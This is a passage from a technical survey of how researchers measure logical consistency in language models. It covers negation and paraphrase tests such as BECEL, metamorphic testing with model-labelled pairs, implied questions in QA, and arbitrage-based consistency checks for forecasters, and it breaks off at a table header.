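Jang and colleagues trained 14 models on these tasks and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows how often three of them broke a requirement:

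| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, BoolQ | 87.2% | 40.8% | 19.7% |
| Negation, MRPC | 90.3% | 84.2% | 25.2% |
| Negation, RTE | 76.9% | 24.6% | 15.9% |
| Negation, SNLI | 15.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Rewording, BoolQ | 20.5% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Rewording, AG-News | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Symmetry, SNLI | 12.1% | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Symmetry, MRPC | 7.6% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
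| Transitivity, SNLI | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Transitivity, WiC | 46.8% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Additive, AG-News | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

BERT-base gave the same answer to opposite questions in 87.2% of BoolQ cases, but gave the same label to opposite hypotheses in only 15.9% of SNLI cases. The lower SNLI rate does not reflect better handling of negation. Jang and colleagues found that almost 68% of SNLI training pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, about twice the share in SNLI as a whole. A model can therefore learn to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not", and that answer is correct for every item in BECEL's SNLI negation test.

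MRPC gives no such help. A negated sentence shares nearly all its words with the original, so a model that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing by their shared words will still call them equivalent. This would explain why RoBERTa-large failed in 84.2% of cases, despite being good at MRPC. T5-large failed in only 25.2%. It was the only one of the three models trained on all the tasks together, so it could apply what it had learned from SNLI. Its lower failure rate fits the explanation, but T5 also differs from RoBERTa in other ways.

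Jang and colleagues then tried to compare the effect of such cues with the effect of a model's design. For BERT-base, the gap between BoolQ and SNLI is 87.2 − 15.9 = 71.3 points. The gap on BoolQ between BERT-base and the best model of similar size, leaving out T5, is 87.2 − 43.5 = 43.7 points. The ratio of the first gap to the second is 1.63, and it was above 1 in every case they examined. They conclude that patterns in the training data matter more than design. But they count the whole gap between two tasks as an effect of these patterns, and BoolQ also has long passages and negative questions that can be ambiguous. Answering "yes" to "Is it not legal?" could mean that it is legal or that it is not. The ratio therefore probably overstates the effect of the cues.

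The results for rewording have a similar explanation. Models rarely changed their answer on AG-News because the topic of a news item usually depends on a few names and technical terms, which a paraphrase keeps, while the answer to a question about a passage can depend on any word.

On WiC, all 14 models broke transitivity in 45% to 53% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing between two answers. These rates cover only cases where a model had answered both source pairs correctly. Those pairs came from the training data, so the models may have remembered the answers without being able to tell the senses of the word apart. SNLI's much larger training set doesn't explain why models broke transitivity less often on it than on WiC. Jang and colleagues retrained two versions of Electra on only 6,000 SNLI pairs, about the size of WiC's training set. Violations rose from 3.3% to 10.0% for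 the smaller version and from 2.5% to 3.3% for the larger one, still far below the rates on WiC.

In a rough human comparison for symmetry, five people answered 30 MRPC questions each and changed one answer out of 150 (0.7%). The best model changed 3.7% of its answers. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

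### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, gave parts of BECEL to the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available that spring and summer. They also changed how violations are counted. In BECEL, whether a rule applies depends on the gold label, not on the model's answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers that two sentences differ in meaning. If the second sentence is then negated, the model should again answer that they differ, but BECEL counts the unchanged answer as a violation.

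Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore added a conditional violation rate, which includes only the items where the model's original answer was correct. The table gives BECEL's own measure first and the conditional rate, where they report one, in brackets:

| Test | Electra-large (2022) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, MRPC | 77.0% | 26.0% (7.0%) | 33.5% (7.6%) |
| Negation, SNLI | 5.4% | 13.0% (1.3%) | 8.5% (1.7%) |
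| Rewording, MRPC | 5.5% | 9.4% | 16.3% |
| Rewording, SNLI | 7.9% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Symmetry, MRPC | 5.3% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Symmetry, RTE | 6.7% | 45.0% (19.7%) | 54.5% (20.7%) |
| Transitivity, WiC | 46.5% | 12.3% | 3.6% |

Using the conditional rate removes most of the apparent failures on negation and more than half of the asymmetry on RTE. The RTE figure falls because a model that wrongly predicts that one sentence entails another is usually right to change its answer when the sentences are swapped. The correction matters less for RoBERTa-large's 84.2% on MRPC. That model usually recognised equivalent sentences (its F1 score was 88.6), so most of its failures must have been real.

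The newer models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, were much better on WiC, but worse than Electra on reworded or swapped sentences. Electra had been trained on each task, while the newer models had only a short instruction and had to infer what counts as "the same meaning". In one example, ChatGPT judged the same pair of sentences by two different standards, each defensible on its own. The first sentence mentioned "six pepperoni pizzas" and the second just "six pizzas". ChatGPT said that they meant the same, because "pizzas" referred to the pepperoni pizzas. When the sentences changed places, it said that they differed, because the type of pizza was different.

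Rewording the prompt reduced GPT-4's asymmetry on RTE from 54.5% to 17.0%, although most other differences between the two prompts were not statistically significant. Adding two worked examples made ChatGPT less consistent on many of the tests. Its asymmetry on MRPC rose from 13.0% to 31.0%, and swapping the order of the two examples changed some of its answers. In Nakamura and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, three examples greatly reduced the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

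Some of these figures come from small samples, because Jang and Lukasiewicz used only 200 items from any test with more than 1,000. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" on SNLI for the main prompt, because the models often confused the two. GPT-4's asymmetry of only 2.0% on SNLI therefore excludes switches from "contradiction" to "neutral", which were by far the most common failure in Blanck and colleagues' experiment.

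The study also included an early test of own-output consistency, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases themselves. ChatGPT changed its answer in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the task, and GPT-4 in 13% to 22%. These rates are close to those for QuillBot's paraphrases. A changed answer could mean that the model wrote a poor paraphrase or that it misjudged a good one, and the rate counts both cases together.

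These results are more than three years old, and comparable figures for current models are hard to find. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) note that scores on NLI datasets have become scarce because developers prefer tests of general reasoning. The closest recent figures come from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, which uses a different set of items, made from templates. It reports almost equal accuracy for GPT-5.4 (98.9%) and OpenAI's older o4-mini (98.6%), but consistency across whole groups of reworded items was 86.6% for GPT-5.4 and 96.9% for o4-mini.

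## Test pairs labelled by the model being tested

Paying people to check every new sentence, as Jang and colleagues did for BECEL's negated sentences, limits the size of a test. It is cheaper to have a program write each new sentence and use the tested model to label how it relates to the original. Suppose a model labels "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face" as entailing each other. These labels imply that the two sentences mean the same thing, so the model should give both the same label after any premise. If it doesn't, its answers conflict, whether or not the sentences really mean the same thing.

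The sentences are still supplied to the tested model, not written by it. Its answers only determine which pairs enter the test and which rule applies to each pair.

The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers call it metamorphic testing. Someone who doesn't know the square of 3,917 can still test a calculator by checking that it gives the same result for −3,917. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to language models. It uses the model's own predictions to decide whether a rule's "if" part holds and then checks whether the "then" part holds too, so the test needs no gold labels.

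### Rewordings that the model accepts as equivalent

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used this method to see whether NLI models change their label when the hypothesis is reworded. Their program works as follows:

1. It takes a premise and hypothesis that the tested model labels correctly.
2. Flan-T5-XL, a separate language model, rewords the hypothesis.
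3. The tested model labels the old and new hypotheses in both orders. The program keeps the rewording only if both labels are "entailment".
4. The program repeats this until it has five rewordings.
5. It puts each rewording in place of the original hypothesis and compares the tested model's new label with the old one.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six models: BART-large, a smaller version of it called DistilBART, RoBERTa-large, and DeBERTa in three sizes. All six had trained on MultiNLI, so MultiNLI's test items are "in domain". SNLI and the three rounds of Adversarial NLI are "out of domain", because the models had no further training on them. The table gives averages over the six models:

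| Dataset | Accuracy on original items | Correct items where at least one of five rewordings changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 89.9% | 12.9% |
| SNLI | 86.7% | 16.5% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 45.3% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 31.6% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 33.0% | 48.2% |

The paper's figures of 12.92% in domain and 23.71% out of domain are the shares of items for which at least one of five rewordings changed the label. They are described in the paper's summary as performance degradations, but they are not drops in accuracy, and more rewordings would make them higher. A single rewording of a MultiNLI item changes the label, on average, between 2.6% of the time (if only one of the five changes it for each item counted) and 12.9% (if all five do). The models labelled 89.9% of the original MultiNLI items correctly, and for about 78% of the items they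 labelled both the original and all five rewordings correctly.

The out-of-domain average also gives too much weight to Adversarial NLI. It weights each dataset by its total number of items, although the test used only those that a model had labelled correctly. Weighting by correctly labelled items gives an average of about 20%. Accuracy in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI was no better than guessing among three labels, so many of the correct answers there must have been lucky. This makes the high rates on that dataset less surprising. Arakelyan and colleagues also suggest that the labels that changed were often guesses.

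They also report that about half of the changes were to the opposite label, but that figure includes every change from "neutral", which has no opposite. For MultiNLI items labelled "entailment", rewording changed the label in 13.4% of cases, but to "contradiction" in only 2.8%. For items labelled "contradiction", it changed the label in 11.2% of cases, and to "entailment" in 3.7%. Most changes were therefore between "neutral" and one of the other two labels.

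DistilBART was only about three points less accurate than BART-large on MultiNLI and SNLI, but its labels changed more often under rewording. At least one label changed for 16.8% of its MultiNLI items and 23.7% of its SNLI items, compared with 12.4% and 15.5% for BART-large. Size made less difference within the DeBERTa family, where the MultiNLI figures were 13.8% for the smallest model and 11.5% for each of the other two.

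### How the model's own labels shape the test

Two annotators checked 100 of the rewordings and judged 99% of them equivalent to the original. But each item has five rewordings, so if 1% of rewordings change the meaning, about 5% of items will have at least one that does, which is not small next to 12.9%. With a sample of 100, the true share of faulty rewordings could be as high as 5%. Some of the changed labels may therefore be correct, because the rewording changed the meaning.

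Even then the model has contradicted itself, because it had labelled the two hypotheses as entailing each other. This is the main advantage of using the model's own labels. In BECEL or ParaRel, a bad rewording can make a consistent model look inconsistent, but here it enters the test only if the model has wrongly labelled it as equivalent to the original. The human check matters for a different claim, that the models are sensitive to changes that preserve meaning.

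If the model applies the definition strictly, the filter also excludes many rewordings that people accept, because the two sentences do not entail each other in both directions. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that annotators found two-way entailment in only 64% of the pairs they considered paraphrases, one-way entailment in 28%, and none in 8%. For example, a sentence saying that someone has a higher chance of getting something does not entail a nearly identical sentence saying that they get it.

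The filter also removes good rewordings that the model fails to recognise, so the results never include this kind of error. Because each model filters its own rewordings, two models can get different tests. A model that accepts only almost identical sentences gets an easier test, which makes comparisons such as BART-large against DistilBART less certain.

### Replacing a word with its opposite

Arakelyan and colleagues needed gold labels to select the items, but Wu and Last do not. Their program looks up the antonyms of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a hypothesis using WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. It chooses the antonym that best fits the other words, as measured by a similarity score. For example, it changes "The whole countryside is scattered with small villages" to "The whole countryside is scattered with large villages". A grammar checker and a BERT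 model trained to recognise acceptable sentences then remove bad results.

The tested model labels each pair of original and altered hypotheses in both orders. The pair stays in the test if both labels are "entailment" or both are "contradiction". The model also labels the premise with each hypothesis, and Wu and Last check the labels against the four transitivity rules of Li and colleagues.

Wu and Last also had three language models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Flan-T5) replace words in 100 sentences. Their replacements were about as good as WordNet's but took longer to produce, so the violation rates come from the WordNet sentences.

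The next table gives these conditional violation rates. The first four columns of figures are for MultiNLI, and the last two give the range across the same four models on SNLI and on WANLI, a collection of machine-written pairs revised by people.

| Rule | BART-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large | ModernBERT | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment → entailment | 8.0% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 9.9% | 5.0–19.4% | 7.1–11.5% |
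| Entailment, contradiction → contradiction | 29.2% | 27.0% | 26.3% | 35.5% | 14.7–28.6% | 11.6–17.5% |
| Neutral, entailment → not contradiction | 3.4% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 1.1–5.7% | 6.9–11.9% |
| Neutral, contradiction → not entailment | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.8–3.2% | 1.6–3.5% |

All four models were more accurate on MultiNLI than on WANLI, but they broke the Berlin rule (second row) about twice as often on MultiNLI. Wu and Last conclude that accuracy on a dataset does not predict consistency on it.

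Blanck and colleagues found far fewer violations of the Berlin rule than Wu and Last did, but they used a different model and different sentences. They also counted only chains whose first two labels were correct, whereas Wu and Last accepted whatever labels the model gave. Many of the violations Wu and Last found may therefore come from a wrong label in the "if" part of the rule rather than a failure to draw the conclusion.

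Their examples support this. In one, the premise is about two economists who studied car-accident claims. The model labelled the premise as entailing "Two qualified researchers looked into vehicular accident insurance claims", and labelled that sentence as contradicting the same sentence with "unqualified" in place of "qualified". It labelled the premise as neutral towards the "unqualified" version. That last label is defensible, since the premise does not give the economists' qualifications. If it is correct, the first label was the mistake.

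In another example, the premise leaves open the possibility of regulating an industry in the future. The original hypothesis is "Regulation is a possibility for the future", and the altered one replaces "future" with "past". The model correctly labelled the premise as entailing the original hypothesis, but wrongly labelled it as entailing the altered one too. It also labelled the two hypotheses as contradicting each other, which is doubtful because regulation could be possible at both times.

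### Opposites that do not reverse the meaning

On MultiNLI, the four models labelled 59% to 61% of the antonym pairs as contradictions in both orders and 14% to 29% as entailments in both orders. The program discarded the remaining 12% to 27%, which had a neutral label or conflicting labels.

Replacing a word with its listed antonym sometimes leaves a sentence's meaning almost unchanged, so the original and the altered sentence can entail each other. Wu and Last examined 100 of these mutual entailments and judged 20% to be mislabelled. Their standard was generous, since they counted replacing "man" with "civilian" as harmless, although a man can be a soldier and a civilian can be a woman.

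The clearest mistakes involve negation. ModernBERT treated "It's not likely you'll forget that" and "It's not improbable you'll forget that" as equivalent, although the second suggests that you may well forget. The "if" part of the rule is false for such pairs, so the test counts a violation when the model labels the premise correctly with both hypotheses.

Some altered sentences make little sense. The acceptability filter let through "The effects of climate stay can be seen" (from "climate change") and "A mother and his mother are taking a walk". In a manual check of 200 sentences, 18% of those the filter accepted were unacceptable. A conflict over such a sentence is weak evidence of faulty logic.

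Wu and Last say that requiring the same label in both orders makes the two hypotheses logically equivalent, which is true for entailment but false for contradiction. "A dog is asleep" and "A dog is awake" contradict each other in both orders if they are about the same dog, but they are not equivalent. For contradictions, the filter only confirms that the model has followed the symmetry rule.

The mistake does not invalidate the results, because the Berlin rule requires only that the two hypotheses contradict each other. But the filter removes pairs on which the model breaks the symmetry rule, so the published rates cover only pairs on which the model has already passed another consistency test.

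Wu and Last's rules are weaker than they need to be for mutual entailments. If the two hypotheses are equivalent and the premise is neutral towards one, it must be neutral towards the other. Under the third row of the table, however, a change is a violation only if the new label is "contradiction", so a model can change from neutral to entailment without penalty. Arakelyan and colleagues count both changes, which may partly explain why they found at least one changed label for 14.3% of neutral MultiNLI items. Their figure is also higher because each item had five chances to fail.

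If two hypotheses are equivalent, a premise that contradicts one must also contradict the other. None of the four rules covers this case, although the filter has already selected the pairs needed to test it.

### Percentages based on a few cases

The results for Adversarial NLI vary widely from round to round. BART-large broke the entailment chain in 0% of cases in round 1, 50% in round 2 and 19% in round 3. DeBERTa-large broke it in 33% of cases in round 1 and 0% in round 2.

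These rates come from very small samples. After the acceptability filter, round 1 had 155 altered hypotheses and round 2 had 156. The four models labelled between 11% and 26% of them as mutual entailments, or about 17 to 40 pairs. The entailment-chain rule applies only to the pairs where the premise also entails the original hypothesis.

Wu and Last do not report how many cases remained, but one can work out an upper limit for BART-large in round 1. It labelled 20 of the 155 pairs (12.9%) as mutual entailments. Its violation rate for the rule that starts with "neutral" and continues with "entailment" was 6.25%, which with at most 20 cases can only be 1 out of 16. That leaves at most four cases for the entailment chain, where its violation rate was 0%.

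The MultiNLI results are much more reliable, since they come from 5,209 altered hypotheses. BART-large labelled about 1,070 of these as mutual entailments and 3,200 as mutual contradictions.

### What one loses without gold labels

Labelling pairs with the model's own outputs allows much larger tests, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sentences. Manino and colleagues made more than 112 million pairs from 10,605 film reviews. They added the same neutral sentence, such as "Here is my review:", to both reviews in a pair and checked whether a RoBERTa model still scored the same review as more positive. The order changed in 4.5% to 10% of cases, depending on the added sentence.

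But the test missed some obvious mistakes. The RoBERTa model classified one review as positive even though the review called the film a "wretched work", and pairs containing that review had a violation rate of 0.0%.

A test that uses a model's own predictions for the "if" part can also select the model's mistakes. Manino and colleagues tested a model that predicts how two words are related. They drew words at random and kept triples in which the model called the first and second words synonyms, and also the second and third. They then checked whether it called the first and third synonyms. It did not in 61% to 81% of cases, depending on the language. Real synonyms are rare among random pairs of words. If only 0.1% of pairs are synonyms and a model wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it accepts about ten false pairs for each true one. Most triples in such a test would then contain at least one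 false prediction. The high rate still shows that the model's answers conflict, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could follow a chain of real synonyms. Synonymy is also not strictly transitive, because a word can have several meanings.

A similar problem arises when a model labels the same pair in both orders, because both labels must be right. The classifier in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) was 92.3% accurate on single labels from the datasets it had trained on. On SICK, it identified the correct two-way relation for only 81.6% of pairs. Some of the difference comes from the change of dataset.

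The larger drawback is that a violation does not show which judgement is wrong. If the rule is valid, a model that labels every pair correctly cannot be inconsistent, since three true statements cannot contradict each other. Wu and Last write that it can, but in their examples they checked only the label between the two hypotheses, and some of those labels are questionable. They count "contradiction" as correct when one hypothesis has officials involved in "religious issues" and the other has officials involved in "secular issues", but the same officials could be involved in both.

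In Arakelyan and colleagues' test, the original answer matches the gold label, so only the new label or the model's judgement of the rewording can be wrong. The human check suggests that the new label is usually the wrong one. Without gold labels, any of the answers could be wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, show how much this matters. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, with 36 kinds of change to the input, such as paraphrases and spelling mistakes. They had gold labels for the original items and used them only to judge the method. The table gives the results for NLI, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

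| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied | 59% | 23% |
| Rule broken | 13% | 6% |

When a model broke a rule, its original answer was correct about two thirds of the time. The original answer was wrong in 29% of cases, and the tests detected only about a fifth of these errors. In the rest, the model usually repeated its mistake after the change.

Cho and colleagues also inspected 967 violations from NLI and three other tasks by hand, and judged 62% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from changes that altered the text too much or too little, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul". Their program assumed that each change had the intended effect, whereas Arakelyan and colleagues asked the tested model to confirm it. Chance also affects whether a test fails. When Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total, 28% failed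 every time, but more than a third failed five times or fewer.

The model may also misunderstand the task rather than the sentences. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) had GPT-3.5 translate NLI items between English, German and Chinese and then answer its own translations. Its answers to the original and translated items matched in 63% to 74% of cases. When it translated the instruction but not the sentences, its answers still matched in only 69% to 81% of cases. It may have understood both sentences equally well each time but applied a different idea of entailment.

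Finding the wrong answer automatically is difficult. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks such as comparing points on a line and reasoning about a family tree. Even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini sometimes contradicted themselves, and two automatic repair methods only partly fixed the conflicts. Cho and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of using violations to choose which items are worth the cost of human labelling.

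## Linked questions in question answering and forecasting

Consistency rules can also link the answers to different ordinary questions. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, give the example of a model that correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?" about a photo, but answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?". An accuracy test with only the first question would not have revealed these contradictions.

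### Deriving new questions from an answer

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that takes a question and its reference answer, the one that annotators gave, and produces a new question whose answer follows. They applied it to VQA, a collection of questions about images, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about paragraphs of text. For VQA, the new questions have yes-or-no answers. The table shows what can follow from "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom":

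| Type | New question and answer | Share of VQA items |
|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | Is this a bathroom? Yes | 56.8% |
| Necessary condition | Is there a bathroom in the picture? Yes | 50.2% |
| Mutual exclusion | Is this a kitchen? No | 34.6% |

SQuAD requires a different method, because each answer must be a phrase from the paragraph. The program turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Zhenjin died in 1285", and generates a question about another part of the statement. One model correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?" but "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?". The program generated at least one new question for 67.3% of VQA items and 73.2% of SQuAD items.

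To check that the new answers follow from the original ones, the researchers showed crowd workers the original question and answer without the image or paragraph, and let them answer the new question or decline. For 100 new questions per dataset, the majority of workers answered 99% of the image questions and 95% of the text questions, and 97% of those answers matched the program's. The majority answered only 13% of unrelated questions about the same images. The implications are therefore mostly valid, though around 4% of the image implications and 8% of the text implications may be doubtful.

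Ribeiro and colleagues derived the implications from the reference answer, but tested a model only on items it had answered correctly. A wrong answer to the new question therefore contradicts the model's own earlier answer. The test leaves out contradictions that follow a wrong first answer, such as when a model is shown one bird, answers "2", and then answers "no" when asked whether there are two.

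Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, removed this restriction. They call a model inconsistent if it answers both that a horse is white and that the same horse is brown, whatever the horse's actual colour. To find related questions in existing datasets, they turned questions and answers into statements and used a BERT model trained on SNLI to label pairs of statements in both orders, so their method depends on the quality of those labels.

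### Results on images and text

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three image models. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered consistently:

| Model | Accuracy on VQA | Equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
| Count | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |

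Guessing randomly between "yes" and "no" would give 50%, so the models did no better than chance on mutual exclusion. A bias towards "yes" could explain much of the pattern, since "yes" is usually right for the first two types and "no" is right for mutual exclusion. VQA encourages this bias because answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time.

The models did even worse when the new question raised a count by one, as in "Are there 2 birds?" after the answer "1". Consistency ranged from 22% to 35%, and Count, a model with a component for counting, scored lowest. Numbers appear in 12.3% of VQA's answers but only 0.3% of its questions, so the models had little chance to learn what a number in a question means.

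Four text models were consistent on 71% to 73% of the new SQuAD questions, under a lenient measure that counted any overlap with the expected phrase as consistent.

Ribeiro and colleagues then added the program's questions to the training data. The image models' consistency rose from 72–75% to 94–95% on new questions from the same program, but only from 72–74% to 76–78% on 3,277 implied questions written by people. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the program's patterns. The questions written by people included negations and some that needed common sense, such as whether double-decker buses have two levels. The text models improved by 7 to 9 points on the program's questions, but by only 0 to 5 points on those written by people. Accuracy on the original questions fell by at most 1.5 points.

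### Opposite questions and chains of causes

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, took questions that compare things or ask about effects and made opposite questions by replacing a word with its antonym, or by adding or removing a negation. For example, replacing "larger" with "smaller" in a question about whether the sun looks larger from Mercury or Earth changes the answer from "Mercury" to "Earth".

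They also chained questions about causes. If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood means more weathering, then a tsunami means more weathering. This inference is not strictly valid, because a cause can also reduce the final effect by another route.

Asai and Hajishirzi added these questions to the training data of a RoBERTa model. In another version they also added a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. For an original question and its opposite, the penalty is:

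|log p − log p′|

Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities for the correct answers to the two questions. For a chain, the penalty is the gap between the log-probability of the conclusion and the sum of the log-probabilities of the two steps. Unlike Li and colleagues' loss, it also penalises a conclusion for being too probable. If the steps have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, a conclusion with probability 0.95 adds 0.28 to the loss, although the three probabilities are logically consistent.

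| Dataset and measure | RoBERTa | With new questions | With new questions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA (causes and effects), accuracy | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| WIQA, violations | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| QuaRel (comparisons of quantities), accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| QuaRel, violations | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| HotpotQA (comparisons of two entities), F1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
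| HotpotQA, violations | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

The largest improvement was on HotpotQA, where the original model often gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. HotpotQA's training data contained no such pairs, and adding about 3,500 new questions removed most of the violations. The penalty helped on QuaRel but slightly worsened both scores on HotpotQA.

Some of the benefit on QuaRel may have come just from more training data. When Asai and Hajishirzi added ordinary paraphrases instead, violations fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, about half the reduction from the full method. On WIQA, which is much larger, paraphrases did not reduce violations.

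The method helped most when labels were scarce. With a fifth of the labelled data, it raised accuracy on WIQA's development set from 61.1% to 73.9%, close to the 74.9% that RoBERTa reached with all the data. On QuaRel it raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.9%, ten points below RoBERTa with all the data.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Both methods start from a known answer, but a consistency rule can also expose a mistake when no answer is known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because an event cannot be likelier than one it implies. Similarly, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. If a model breaks either rule, we can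 tell before the event that at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four kinds of rule. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Rule | Test items | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | 104 questions, three paraphrases each | 30.8% | 12.5% |
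| Some quantities can only rise or only fall | 50 quantities, five future years each | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 pairs of events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers quantities such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, which cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre record time, which cannot rise. The fourth compares two ways of calculating the probability that events A and B both happen: the probability of B times that of A given B, and the probability of A times that of B given A.

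The violation rates for different rules are not directly comparable. A strong violation of the negation rule means that the two probabilities add up to less than 0.80 or more than 1.20. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two results, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. This stricter standard partly explains GPT-4's much higher rate on Bayes' rule.

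Randomness explains only some of the failures. The researchers took the median of several forecasts for each question. When they repeated identical questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations found with paraphrases.

They also told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five items and could be chance, but the improvement on negation did not carry over to the other rules.

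Even a system with superhuman ability can break simple consistency rules. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 random positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or mirroring such a board makes no difference to the game, but in 0.6% of cases it changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

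*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate scores for each rule with a single measure based on arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit from conflicting prices. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55, and is willing to trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets for a total of $1.15, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader pays $1 and keeps a guaranteed $0.15.

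A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it fits some probability distribution. Checking each event against its negation is not enough to rule out a Dutch book. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a forecaster gives each a 0.40 chance of winning and a 0.60 chance of losing. Each pair adds up to 1, but a trader can sell the forecaster tickets on all three candidates for $1.20, pay $1 on the winning ticket, and keep $0.20. Andrews describes a calculation over all possible outcomes that finds a Dutch book if one exists. If it finds none, no other test of the same probabilities can reveal a contradiction.

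The $0.15 profit assumes a single trade at fixed prices. If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat the trade and make an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which each trade moves the price. For a probability p for the event and q for its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 score about 0.023, and the trader moves the prices to 0.526 and 0.474, which add up to 1. The same gap scores higher when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10 and score 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90 and score 0.057, though both totals are off by 0.10. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failed check.

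The profit can also be understood without a market, as an improvement in forecasting score. The logarithmic score rates forecasts by the log of the probability they gave to what happened. Replacing 0.60 and 0.55 with 0.526 and 0.474 improves the total score by 0.023 regardless of the outcome. An inconsistency therefore proves that better forecasts were available and gives a minimum for how much the score could have improved.

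Forecasts that pass the check can still be inaccurate. Forecasts of 0.526 and 0.474 are consistent, but so are 0.99 and 0.01, and the check doesn't show which pair is closer to the truth. A forecaster who gives a desert a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather every day would pass, even though deserts rarely get rain.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

More consistent forecasts could still tend to be more accurate in practice. Paleka and colleagues tested this with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The questions were about events that happened after the models' training data ended and whose outcomes were known by September 2024. GPT-4o combined the questions into groups that tested ten consistency rules, and an automatic check rejected faulty groups.

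The researchers compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the failure rate of OpenAI's o1-mini and the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. Each cell lists the result for the forecasting sites first, then for news questions. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

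| Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation | Always 50% passes |
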